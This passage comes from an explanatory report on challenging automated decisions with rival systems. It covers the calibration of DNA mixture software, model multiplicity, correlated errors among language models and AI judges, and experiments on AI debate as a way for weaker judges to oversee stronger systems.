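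The weaker rival probably wouldn't change the result of a civil case, since 65% is still more likely than not, but the stronger one would. In a criminal trial, even the original 82% falls well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt, so the challenger would need a rival only if there were other evidence against her.

These figures assume that the two systems make their mistakes independently, which systems built in similar ways may not do.

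### Measuring calibration

DNA programs report the strength of the evidence as a likelihood ratio instead of a yes or no, so a single miss rate does not describe them well. A decider also cannot multiply two programs' ratios together, as she might with separate pieces of evidence, because both programs interpret the same peaks. She needs to know how often each program has been right when it reported a ratio of a given size. A program is calibrated if its results prove right as often as their reported strength implies.

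Bright, Dukes and colleagues (2019), in *Applying calibration to LRs produced by a DNA interpretation software*, used this test on STRmix. Buckleton and colleagues later applied it to STRmix and EuroForMix, using data from *A comparison of likelihood ratios obtained from EuroForMix and STRmix™* (Cheng, Bleka and colleagues, 2021), a joint study by developers of both programs. The data included 338 comparisons with people whose DNA was in the mixture and 31,912 with people whose DNA was not. The odds that a randomly chosen comparison involves a true contributor are therefore about 1 to 94.

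A ratio of 100 should raise those odds to about even, and a ratio of 1,000 should raise them to about 11 to 1. So among results between 100 and 1,000, somewhere between 51% and 91% should belong to true contributors. Buckleton and colleagues sorted the results by size and counted:

| Likelihood ratio | Expected share of true contributors | STRmix | EuroForMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 1–10% | 4 of 86 (5%) | 3 of 2,076 (0.1%) |
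| 10–100 | 10–51% | 2 of 20 (10%) | 3 of 154 (2%) |
| 100–1,000 | 51–91% | 4 of 6 (67%) | 5 of 32 (16%) |
| 1,000–10,000 | 91–99% | 12 of 15 (80%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| 10,000–100,000 | 99.1–99.9% | 11 of 13 (85%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |
| 100,000–1 million | above 99.9% | 9 of 13 (69%) | 12 of 15 (80%) |

EuroForMix overstated the evidence against non-contributors throughout this range. STRmix did well for likelihood ratios up to 1,000 but fell short above that. Buckleton and colleagues caution that the counts at high ratios are too small to expect accuracy.

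That warning is fair for the exact percentages, but it doesn't easily explain the bottom row. Turing's rule, which underlies the limit Perlin used in *Mills*, also applies to non-contributors. A calibrated program gives a non-contributor a ratio above x at most once in x times, so among 31,912 non-contributors, the expected number above 100,000 is at most 0.3. STRmix produced four and EuroForMix three. The comparisons presumably reuse many of the same mixtures, so one or two difficult samples could account for these errors. Still, in this dataset both programs overstated the evidence in the range that contains STRmix's best estimate of 526,000 in *Hillary*.

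*Are low LRs reliable?* (2020) applies Turing's rule to low likelihood ratios. It reports that non-contributors received misleading support much less often than the rule allows, and treats this as strong evidence that low ratios are reliable. But the rule only sets an upper limit on how often this happens. In the data from Cheng and colleagues, EuroForMix gave 193 non-contributors a ratio above 10, when the rule allows about 3,190, yet its ratios between 10 and 100 were still badly calibrated.

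Good calibration isn't enough either, because a program that returned a ratio of 1 for every sample would be perfectly calibrated but useless. A decider also needs to know how well a program separates contributors from non-contributors, and whether its test samples resembled the one in dispute.

### Why EuroForMix and STRmix disagree about innocent people

The largest group of differences between EuroForMix and STRmix concerns people whose DNA is not in the sample. EuroForMix often gives them likelihood ratios near 1, while STRmix gives much lower ones. Buckleton and colleagues trace this to how each program handles uncertain quantities, such as each contributor's share of the DNA and how much peak heights vary by chance.

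STRmix averages over many plausible values of these quantities, guided by the laboratory's past data. EuroForMix, as most laboratories use it, looks for the single set of values that best fits the peaks, once assuming that the suspect contributed and once assuming that he did not. Including a suspect who did not contribute makes the peaks harder to explain, but the program can compensate by choosing different values. In some of these tests, the fitted variability of peak heights was more than three times as high when the non-contributor was included as when he was not. The program's ratio compares the best fit that includes the suspect with the best fit that excludes him, so a false claim that he contributed looks more plausible than it should.

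For example, when EuroForMix gave the invented fifth person a likelihood ratio above a million, the two hypotheses it compared differed in the contributors' estimated proportions as well as in whether he was present. With him in the mixture, it estimated that three people had contributed about equally. Without him, it estimated that one person had contributed about twice as much as another, and the third almost nothing.

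In a harsher test on the same mixture, researchers made 10,000 false profiles by drawing at random from the real donors' alleles. EuroForMix gave 99.98% of them a ratio above 1. STRmix did better but still gave 41% of them a ratio above 1. Few real suspects would resemble the donors this closely.

STRmix's developers, who took part in this diagnosis, declare no financial interest in the program. Their explanation is more credible because the mathematicians Ronald Meester and Klaas Slooten had predicted the effect from theory, and because a third program gives results close to STRmix's. That program copies most of STRmix's biological model but searches for answers differently. Its agreement helps to show that the difference comes from the method and not from a coding error. It is weaker evidence that STRmix is right, since the two programs share so many assumptions.

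EuroForMix's flexibility also makes it less likely to exclude a true contributor because of a rare mutation or an error in the input. On the same difficult mixture, it gave one true contributor a likelihood ratio of 1.8 billion, while STRmix gave him about 2,800.

Two programs can give vastly different ratios without either being misleading. For a non-contributor in another mixture from that exercise, EuroForMix gave 1 in 230 and STRmix gave 1 in 107 trillion. These differ by a factor of nearly 500 billion, but both correctly favour the hypothesis that his DNA was absent. A decider who knows how the programs work should expect such conflicts. If EuroForMix gives a suspect a ratio of 5 and STRmix gives 1 in 10,000, the likely explanation is EuroForMix's known weakness with non-contributors, and STRmix's result deserves more weight.

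Researchers can also create differences by misusing the programs. Riman and colleagues compared the two on mixtures with known contributors, but first cleaned the data with other software. According to Buckleton and colleagues, this removed some stutter peaks that both programs needed to model the sample properly.

### Four programs on the same German samples

Templin, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) compared four programs, including STRmix and EuroForMix, in the German study *Einsatz vollkontinuierlicher Modelle zur biostatistischen Bewertung forensischer DNA-analytischer Befunde*. They made 19 samples from five volunteers' blood, deliberately using small amounts of DNA, and tested 60 pairs of hypotheses. Every program received the same data and ran on its recommended or default settings.

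Repeated runs of the same program usually differed by less than a factor of ten. The highest and lowest results from different programs often differed by more than a factor of 1,000, and for one four-person mixture by more than a factor of a million. Hahn, Anslinger and colleagues (2022) put most of these gaps at a factor of between 100 and 10,000 in the accompanying guidelines, *Gemeinsame Empfehlungen der Projektgruppe „Biostatistische DNA-Berechnungen“ und der Spurenkommission zur biostatistischen Bewertung*.

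Templin and colleagues point out that a gap of this size matters only if the ratios are low. Nobody would change their mind about a ratio of 10²³ because another program gave 10¹⁸. But a second program might give a ratio below 1 where the first gave 10,000, and the guidelines cite a disputed case of this kind between STRmix and TrueAllele. This is part of the reason for the cut-off at a million, below which German laboratories should describe the result in words instead of reporting the number. The guidelines also treat a ratio between 1 and 1 in a million as having limited value.

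Berger, Buckleton and three colleagues criticised the cut-off in a commentary on the guidelines. In *Authors' response*, Hahn, Courts and colleagues (2023) concede that nobody had fully calibrated the four programs as their makers recommended, so incomplete set-up may explain some of the variation. They deny that the cut-off withholds important information from courts. They explain that a German forensic expert works for the court, not for either party, and that another expert with the same data should reach the same conclusion. Experts would not be interchangeable if their conclusions depended on which program their laboratory had bought.

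The calibration results give the cut-off some support. In the data from Cheng and colleagues, neither program gave any non-contributor a ratio between one million and one billion, though both made mistakes at every level below a million. But a single cut-off for every program is crude, because STRmix was well calibrated between 1 and 1,000 in that test, and a court that heard no number would lose some usable evidence.

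### When equally good models disagree

Sometimes the two systems are equally accurate. Suppose two loan models each make 100 mistakes on the same 1,000 applicants, and 60 of those mistakes concern the same people. Each model then makes 40 mistakes that the other avoids, so they disagree about 80 applicants, and each is right in 40 of those cases. Whenever two yes-or-no models make the same number of mistakes on the same cases, each is right in exactly half of their disagreements, so the decider can't use overall accuracy to choose which one to believe.

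Models with nearly equal accuracy can give different predictions for the same person, which researchers call model multiplicity, or predictive multiplicity. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2020), Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun measured it on data used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. A model only 1% less accurate than the best one gave a different prediction for more than 17% of the people. Across all the models within that margin, the prediction for 44% of the people depended on the choice of model.

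When two models lead to different decisions on a loan application, the decision depends on the bank's choice of model, but neither model is necessarily wrong. If one model estimates an applicant's risk of default at 19% and another estimates it at 21%, both may be reasonable estimates from the available data. A bank with a 20% cut-off would approve her using the first model and refuse her using the second. Even if she later repays the loan, that does not prove the 21% estimate wrong, since most people with that risk repay.

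In *Model Multiplicity* (2022), Emily Black, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas argue that a developer can choose among equally accurate models for some other good quality, such as treating groups more equally. But they also argue, as do Freiesleben and colleagues, that someone whom another model would have accepted can reasonably ask why they were rejected. In work published in 2024, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues suggest training many models on resampled versions of the same data and declining to make a prediction when the models disagree too much.

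A bank could reply that it has to choose some model and some cut-off, and that applicants near the cut-off will always be close to the opposite result. This is a good answer if the bank chose the model before it received the application and uses it for everyone. It is less convincing if a large share of applicants would get a different result from another model that is just as good, because then the problem extends beyond a few borderline cases.

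Multiplicity also weakens a challenger's evidence. If 44% of people can find a nearly optimal model that changes their result, the existence of such a model is weak evidence that the original prediction was wrong, so it matters how the challenger found the model.

### Choosing a rival after seeing its answer

A guilty person who tries ten independent rival systems, each of which misses 5% of guilty people, has about a 40% chance that at least one clears her. If she reports only that result, it looks like a single test by a good system.

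In the insurance example, one strong rival chosen in advance would lower the chance of fraud from 82% to 19%. If the claimant tried ten such rivals and the decider knows only that at least one cleared her, the chance is about 64%. This selection makes the strong rival's "no" about as informative as the weak rival's. If the decider learned that the other nine had all flagged the claim, the decider could be almost certain of fraud. Real systems tend to share mistakes, so a search through ten of them for one that clears a fraudulent claim would usually succeed less than 40% of the time.

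Proponents can also look for a program that supports their case. In *Hillary*, the prosecution went to STRmix after TrueAllele's results had not helped its case. If two independent programs each wrongly implicate 5% of innocent people, an innocent person tested with both has a nearly 10% chance of being implicated by at least one.

A party can also search for a different result within one program by varying its settings. *The impact of considering different numbers of contributors in identification problems* examined real casework samples and assumed one contributor fewer than the expert had estimated. Most likelihood ratios changed by less than a factor of ten, but the largest change was by a factor of about 10⁸ for STRmix and 10²¹ for EuroForMix. STRmix returned an error or a ratio of zero in 87% of cases, so it offered less room for such a search than these figures suggest.

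Turing's rule limits how often a search across programs can produce a misleading result. If every program is calibrated, the chance that at least one of ten gives a true contributor a ratio of 1 in x or lower is at most 10 in x, even if their errors are related. A search of ten programs could therefore find a ratio of 1 in 20 or lower for a true contributor up to half the time, but a ratio of 1 in a million or lower at most once in 100,000 times. A decider who knows the number of runs could allow for the search by dividing the strength of the reported result by that number. This works only if the programs are calibrated at the strength in question, and the errors above 100,000 in the data from Cheng and colleagues are a reason for caution.

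### Disclosing every run or fixing the method in advance

The simplest remedy is to make each party disclose every run. The decision-maker would then see that nine rival systems had flagged the claimant and one had cleared her. Hahn and colleagues recommend something similar for repeated laboratory tests of one sample. They say an expert who analyses the tests separately and finds that they conflict should report each result and discuss possible causes of the difference.

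Requiring disclosure of every result is easier in Germany, where the expert has no client. In an adversarial trial, an innocent defendant might decide not to test at all if the prosecution would see every result. If she ran ten programs that each wrongly flag 5% of innocent people, there would be a 40% chance that at least one would flag her. If only one did, the nine clearances should outweigh it, but her lawyer may not trust a jury to see that. A narrower rule would require her to disclose only how many systems she ran and how she chose the one she reported, which is enough for the correction based on Turing's rule. A lawyer might still object that this reveals defence strategy.

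Kalafut and colleagues prefer to fix the method beforehand, as a laboratory's standard procedure does. They warn against "LR shopping", in which an analyst looks at the results before choosing which likelihood ratio to recommend. But a laboratory with a fixed procedure can repeat a poor setting in every case, and, as the California reruns showed, the procedure can hide how much the answer depends on that setting.

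A challenger has nothing to contest until the challenged system has produced its output, so she can't choose a rival system before then. But she can name the rival system's program, version and settings before she sees its answer, and lodge that choice with the court or the other side. The decision-maker could then treat the result as a single test.

Even this would not stop a party from choosing a program by its reputation. A prosecutor who knows that EuroForMix tends to give non-contributors ratios near 1, where STRmix would give strong evidence of exclusion, can name EuroForMix in advance and run it only once. The routine comparisons that Matthews and colleagues recommend would prevent this if the laboratory ran the same programs in every case and neither party chose them. Laboratories would then have to validate several programs instead of one and decide how much weight to give each before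 any conflict arose.

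## Whether the second system makes the same mistakes as the first

The insurance example assumed that system B is no more likely to misjudge an honest claim if system A has misjudged it. Real systems' errors are often correlated, so premise 3 can easily be false.

Accuracy rates don't show whether two systems make the same mistakes. Suppose systems A and B each wrongly flag 40 of the same 800 honest claims, a false alarm rate of 5%. If their errors are independent, about two honest claims will appear on both lists. If 24 appear on both, the false alarm rates are unchanged, but an honest claimant whom A has flagged has a 60% chance of being flagged by B, instead of 5%.

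### How shared mistakes change the flag example

Of the 220 claims that A flagged, 180 (82%) were fraudulent. If B detects 95% of fraud but repeats 60% of A's false alarms, it clears 9 of the 180 fraudulent claims and 16 of the 40 honest ones. So 9 of the 25 claims that B clears (36%) are fraudulent, compared with 19% if the two systems' errors were independent. B flags the other 171 fraudulent claims and 24 honest ones, so a flag from B raises the chance of fraud from 82% to only 88%, compared with 99% if the errors were independent.

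The shared mistakes weaken B's "yes" much more than its "no". A "yes" used to multiply the odds of fraud by 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19, and now multiplies them by 0.95 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.6. A "no" used to divide the odds by 19 and now divides them by 8. We would expect B to agree both when A is right and when A has made a mistake that B shares, whereas a shared false alarm can't produce a contradiction.

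Correlated errors are therefore worst for a party who offers a second system's output as confirmation. A "no" from the second system keeps most of its value for a challenger. In a civil dispute, a 36% probability that the accusation is true would still favour her if there were no other evidence. But fewer honest claimants will obtain a "no". If the errors were independent, B would clear 38 of the 40 honest claimants whom A flagged. With correlated errors, it clears 16. The other 24 are worse off than before they asked, because a second system seems to confirm the accusation.

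Shared misses have the opposite effect. If B tends to miss the same frauds as A, more of B's misses fall on claims that A never flagged. If only 4 of B's 10 misses, instead of 9, were among the claims A flagged, B's "no" would lower the chance of fraud to 20%, even with the shared false alarms. A challenger therefore needs to know which kind of mistake the systems share.

### Where shared mistakes come from

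Two models that learn from the same data can learn the same errors. If two insurers train fraud models on the same investigators' past decisions, for example, both models may pick up the investigators' prejudices. Developers also adapt the same general-purpose base model for many products, and some train new models on the outputs of existing ones, which can pass mistakes on.

Otherwise unrelated systems can still receive the same flawed input, but they may react to it differently. Riman and colleagues ran STRmix and EuroForMix on a two-person DNA mixture whose data file still contained two false peaks. STRmix gave one of the true contributors a likelihood ratio of about 1 in 20, wrongly favouring his absence, while EuroForMix gave him about 13,000. When the researchers removed the peaks, the ratios rose to about 6 and 40,000. The false peaks had lowered both ratios, but only STRmix had reached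 the wrong conclusion, so comparing the two results would have exposed the problem. Contamination is harder to catch by comparing programs, because the stray DNA really is in the sample and a program that reports it is working correctly.

### Measurements on language models

Most of the research is on language models, the systems behind chatbots. Its figures may not apply to fraud models, which usually work from tables of data, or to DNA programs.

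Kim, Garg and colleagues studied two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). In one, 71 models answered about 14,000 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. In the other, which had 349 models and more options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

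A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer in more than 99.8% of the cases where both were wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related. A challenger who used one to check the other because they came from different companies would have learned almost nothing.

Agreement on wrong answers is an imperfect measure of how similar models are, because a tempting wrong option can attract models that have little else in common. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and suggests that attractive wrong options were often the cause. But it makes little difference to a challenger why the second system repeats the first one's error.

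Overall agreement is misleading too, since accurate models agree often just by being right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. A common correction is:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

If those two models were both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, their similarity would be (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or 0.5. Goel, Strüber and colleagues refined this measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Their version counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability each model assigned to each answer. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

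Newer models show the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 test cases with known solutions. The models were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always fail together. For two systems with the same error rate e and error correlation ρ:

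chance that the second is wrong when the first is wrong = e + ρ(1 − e)

If both systems have an error rate of 8% and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, the chance that the second system is wrong when the first is wrong is about 60%. The figure in the insurance example is therefore realistic for strong language models.

Nobody has established why strong models so often fail on the same cases. When Hossain and colleagues added three Gemini models, errors were about as correlated between companies (0.42) as among the Gemini models (0.40). Adjusting for each case's difficulty for weaker models barely changed the result. The team also trained three small models with a common method for improving answers, and the models' errors became slightly less correlated.

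### Why many agreeing systems may add little

A proponent may offer several systems that agree, as Cybergenetics did in *Anderson*. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much such agreement is worth by asking nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were logically related. If n systems have an average error correlation of ρ, the number of independent votes they are worth is roughly:

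n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent models with the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. In each of the three most correlated pairs, the two models came from different companies.

Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as correct, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But the correlation was slightly higher, at 0.44, on a separate test that did not use crowd opinion as the standard. *SynthAVE* (2026), a shopping-data project, found that 21 judges, many of them the same model with different prompts, were worth about 2.6 independent votes.

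Correlations between pairs of systems can also understate how often every system in a group fails on the same problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%, more than twice the 2.3% that the pairwise correlations implied. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the excess, since correct answers to those problems would be marked wrong. If there are cases that every available system gets wrong, a person wrongly accused in one of them could try dozens of other systems without finding one that contradicts the first.

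### Evidence from DNA programs and other systems

Other kinds of AI systems also fail on the same cases. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups and Bommasani, 2023) examined commercial and other deployed systems for text, images and speech across eleven datasets. In each area, some users were misclassified by every available system.

The evidence on DNA programs is more encouraging. Riman and colleagues compared STRmix and EuroForMix on 1,257 true contributors and as many non-contributors. STRmix gave 26 of the true contributors a likelihood ratio below 1, and EuroForMix correctly gave most of them a ratio above 1. In two cases STRmix returned a ratio of zero while EuroForMix's ratio strongly supported the person's presence. The researchers investigated both cases because the programs disagreed, and a longer STRmix run corrected the errors.

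Part of this apparent independence arises because EuroForMix gave 209 non-contributors a ratio above 1, compared with 17 for STRmix, so it would be expected to include many people whom STRmix excluded. Some samples were also difficult for both programs. The same four-person mixture produced each program's largest ratio for a non-contributor, 587 for STRmix and 167 for EuroForMix.

A defendant whom STRmix has linked to a sample needs to know how many of STRmix's 17 false inclusions EuroForMix also made. Riman and colleagues published both programs' results for every comparison, so her expert could count the shared errors.

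### AI judges and related models

A court or company might ask a third AI system to decide between the first two. That system could share one side's mistakes and so fail to notice them. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers from 39 others without an answer key. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, 51% to 41%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for how accurate those models were.

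It is less clear whether AI judges also favour their own answers. A judge that can't solve a problem may choose its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. This uncertainty accounted for about 90% of the self-preference measured in earlier experiments, and only about half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant.

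Later studies disagree about whether AI judges favour their own writing. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested judges on medical answers and found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias, so the judges were probably responding to something in the text. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable preference for a model's own writing, but cites an experiment in which judges favoured other models from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points. The evidence that judges favour similar models is stronger than the evidence that they favour themselves, so hiding the names of the two systems is not enough, and a third system that judges them ought to be unrelated to both.

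### What a court could require as proof of independence

A court could start by asking each side what its system is built on, what data it was trained on, whether that data included the other system's outputs, and whether both systems received the same input file. The answers can reveal dependence between the systems but can't rule it out. In Kohli's most correlated pairs, the two systems had different makers, and the two models that Kim and colleagues found to make nearly identical errors had no known connection.

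Validating both systems on the same cases would give better proof. The useful figure is the share of the first system's mistakes that the second repeats. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposes a related measure, the observed rate of joint failure divided by the rate expected by chance. In the insurance example, that ratio is 24 ÷ 2, or 12. This ratio is harder to use in a single case, because the same value can mean that the second system repeats the first's mistakes often or rarely, depending on how often each system errs.

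Hossain and colleagues suggest using a small set of trusted examples to identify shared mistakes, but the set has to contain enough mistakes. If A made 40 false alarms in a test and B repeated 24, the true repetition rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 75%. The chance of fraud after B's "no" would then be between 29% and 47%. Collecting 40 false alarms takes 800 honest claims when A wrongly flags 5% of them, but 40,000 when it wrongly flags one in a thousand.

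Fingerprint researchers have run tests of this kind on people. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025) describes an FBI study in which 156 examiners each compared 100 pairs of prints. Different examiners reproduced 15% of the false exclusions but none of the false identifications, though there were few false identifications and one examiner made most of them. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012), examiners who saw the same prints again after several months repeated 30% of their own false exclusions. The studies used different prints, but together they suggest that asking a second examiner catches more errors than asking the first one again.

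The second analysis should also be blind to the first. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, argue that a second forensic examiner who knows the first one's conclusion tends to reinforce errors instead of catching them. The same could happen when an analyst who knows the first system's result chooses the second system's settings, or when a language model's prompt includes the first system's report.

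A party who relies on agreement between the systems should have the heavier burden of proving that they are independent. In the example, agreement divides the odds of an honest mistake by 19 if the systems are independent, but by only 1.6 if they are not. Without a joint test, the court in *Anderson* could not know how many independent checks the five extra programs amounted to. A challenger who offers a contradictory result has less to prove. A judge who is unsure whether the systems share false alarms could admit the challenger's evidence and give it somewhat less weight.

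### When the more independent system is less accurate

The easiest way to find a system that makes different mistakes may be to choose a bad one. Hossain and colleagues' results give this some support. The errors of the leading models they tested had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of five small open models, but the small models were right just 66% of the time.

The insurance example shows what such a rival would be worth. Suppose it detects 66% of fraud, wrongly flags 34% of honest claims, and errs independently of A:

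| Rival system | Chance of fraud if it clears the claim | Chance of fraud if it also flags the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and independent | 19% | 99% |
| Accurate, but repeats 60% of A's false alarms | 36% | 88% |
| Inaccurate but independent | 70% | 90% |

The objection holds for challenges. A claimant would do much better with the accurate rival, even though it shares many of A's false alarms, because the inaccurate rival clears so many fraudulent claims that its clearance is weak evidence that a claim is honest. An insurer checking its own flags to confirm them would learn slightly more from the inaccurate rival, because the accurate one repeats most of A's false alarms.

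Mixing strong and weak systems also gives uneven results. On the 400 test cases, a majority vote of all 11 models was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a vote of GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On 300 cases about the safety of answers, where the strong models had less of an advantage, the larger group was right more often, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%. Chen found that among groups whose models were equally good, those with less correlated errors did better. A challenger should first look for rivals that are accurate on cases like hers, then choose the one that repeats the fewest of the challenged system's false alarms.

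## Experiments in which AI systems argue before a weaker judge

Even if a challenger has an accurate rival system and a court willing to consider its output, the person deciding the case may be unable to tell which system is right, because she usually knows less about the subject than the developers of either one. Researchers on AI oversight face a similar problem, because they want people to be able to supervise systems more knowledgeable than themselves. One proposed solution is debate between AI systems, and several teams have measured how often it leads a judge to the right answer.

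### How debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game between two AI systems. Each system receives a question and states an answer, then they take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Because one system's win is the other's loss, each has a reason to expose the other's false statements.

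"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two systems debating where to go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge follows this one line of argument, rather than hearing every point about the two places, until it reaches something she can decide for herself. If both systems have made their best replies, that point should settle the question.

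The method depends on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question.

Here is how a debate could narrow a false claim to one checkable line. Suppose a bank's system claims that a borrower missed nine payments in 64 months, when she really missed eight. The judge has no time to read 64 bank statements. Instead, she makes the bank's system say how many payments the borrower missed in each half of the period, and a rival system picks the half where the number is wrong. They repeat this until one month is left:

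| Months in dispute | Missed payments, according to the bank's system | True number |
|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 9 | 8 |
| 1–32 | 5 | 4 |
| 17–32 | 3 | 2 |
| 17–24 | 2 | 1 |
| 21–24 | 1 | 0 |
| 21–22 | 1 | 0 |
| 22 | 1 | 0 |

The judge looks up month 22, sees that the borrower paid, and rejects the bank's total. Choosing other numbers would not have helped the bank's system, because a false total cannot be the sum of two correct half-totals. A record of a million payments would need to be halved only 20 times to reach a single payment. Irving and colleagues use the same method to check a count of the prime numbers below a very large limit.

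The example works only if the rival knows which half is wrong and the judge can trust the bank statement. If the bank recorded the payment wrongly, the debate will lead the judge to the wrong answer.

### What the theory assumes

Irving and colleagues also proved a result about how much a debate can achieve in principle. They replace the human judge with a program, H, that can do only quick calculations, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. On its own, H can answer only easy questions. If an adviser gives it a possible solution, H can also answer questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. With two debaters, the answer to question q is yes if:

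there is a statement x such that, for every reply y, H(q, x, y) = 1

Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question, a debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a limited amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of moves.

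The proof assumes optimal play, which means both debaters always find the best available statement, however much computing that takes. A rival that has to guess which half of the borrower's record contains the error may pick the other half and lose a case it should have won. The proof also assumes that the judge has no biases or lapses of attention. Irving and colleagues presented it as an analogy and did not expect real systems to reach this limit.

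The experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used pictures of handwritten digits. An AI judge that saw six randomly chosen pixels identified the digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the judge sided with the honest one in 88.9% of games. Part of that rise came from the judge having to choose between only two digits instead of ten. A fairer comparison is a version in which the liar did not have to name a digit in advance, so the judge still chose among all ten. The honest program won 74.4% of those games. The gap between the two versions shows how much a liar gains from being able to change its answer, which is a reason to make both parties in a hearing state their positions early.

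### Early experiments with hidden texts

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters, many from New York University's debate team. Judges chose between two answers to a hard question about a science fiction story they were not allowed to read. The debaters had the story and could show the judge short passages, which the software marked as genuine quotations. The study compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, which is correct half the time, while the judge asks questions.

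Judges chose correctly in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, although debates revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies where the judge chose wrongly, the judge had failed to get decisive evidence from the consultant that an opponent in a debate could have quoted. In debates where the judge chose wrongly, the most common problem was that the honest debater had overlooked or misused important evidence.

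Debate gave no advantage when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, partly because it kept repeating quotations that the judge had already seen. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from a later version of GPT-4 by generating 16 drafts of each argument and using the most persuasive one. They also tested how judges did with no help at all:

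| Debaters or consultants | Judges | Debate | Consultancy | No help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | 84% | 74% | not tested |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | 78% | 80% | not tested |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | AI | 76% | 54% | 48% |

Khan and colleagues found that AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, and less accurate as consultants did. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports the improvement described in its title, but no such improvement from training consultants to persuade. This is encouraging for adversarial proceedings, where each side will look for a persuasive system. But Khan and colleagues warn that their results depend on verified quotations, because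 without them a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer was right.

### When the judge already has the evidence

Hiding the text gives the debaters something useful to tell the judge. In many disputes, though, the decision-maker can see the same material as the systems but has difficulty understanding it.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested AI judges on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions. Debate beat consultancy throughout. But compared with the judge answering alone, debate clearly helped only on reading tasks where the judge lacked the text, and even there the weakest judge gained nothing. On the other tasks the benefit was small or absent. On the reading tasks, the judges did best when they were given the text. A decision-maker who can read the underlying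 record should probably do so before hearing two systems argue about it.

Consultancy is also easy to beat, because the consultant is wrong half the time by design. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the judge in a consultancy. A bank's system, however, is presumably right more than half the time. Kenton and colleagues also ran a version in which the first system argued for whichever answer it thought correct. Unopposed, it persuaded judges about equally well whether it was right or wrong. When a second system argued for the other answer, judges were much better at rejecting the first system's mistakes and somewhat worse at accepting its correct answers.

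This is the closest experiment to a challenge by a rival system, and it shows that such a challenge can lead judges to reject more right answers. In an invented example, a bank's system is right in 84 of 100 cases, and a judge who hears only that system accepts 95% of its answers, whether right or wrong. She accepts about 15 wrong answers and rejects about 4 right ones. If a rival argues the other side and she then accepts 55% of the wrong answers and 85% of the right ones, she accepts only about 9 wrong answers but rejects about 13 right ones, so she makes slightly more mistakes overall. Kenton and colleagues saw the same pattern on the reading tasks, where the first system was right 88% of the time and adding an opponent lowered the judges' overall accuracy. A criminal court might accept that trade-off, since convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one, but a lender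 might not.

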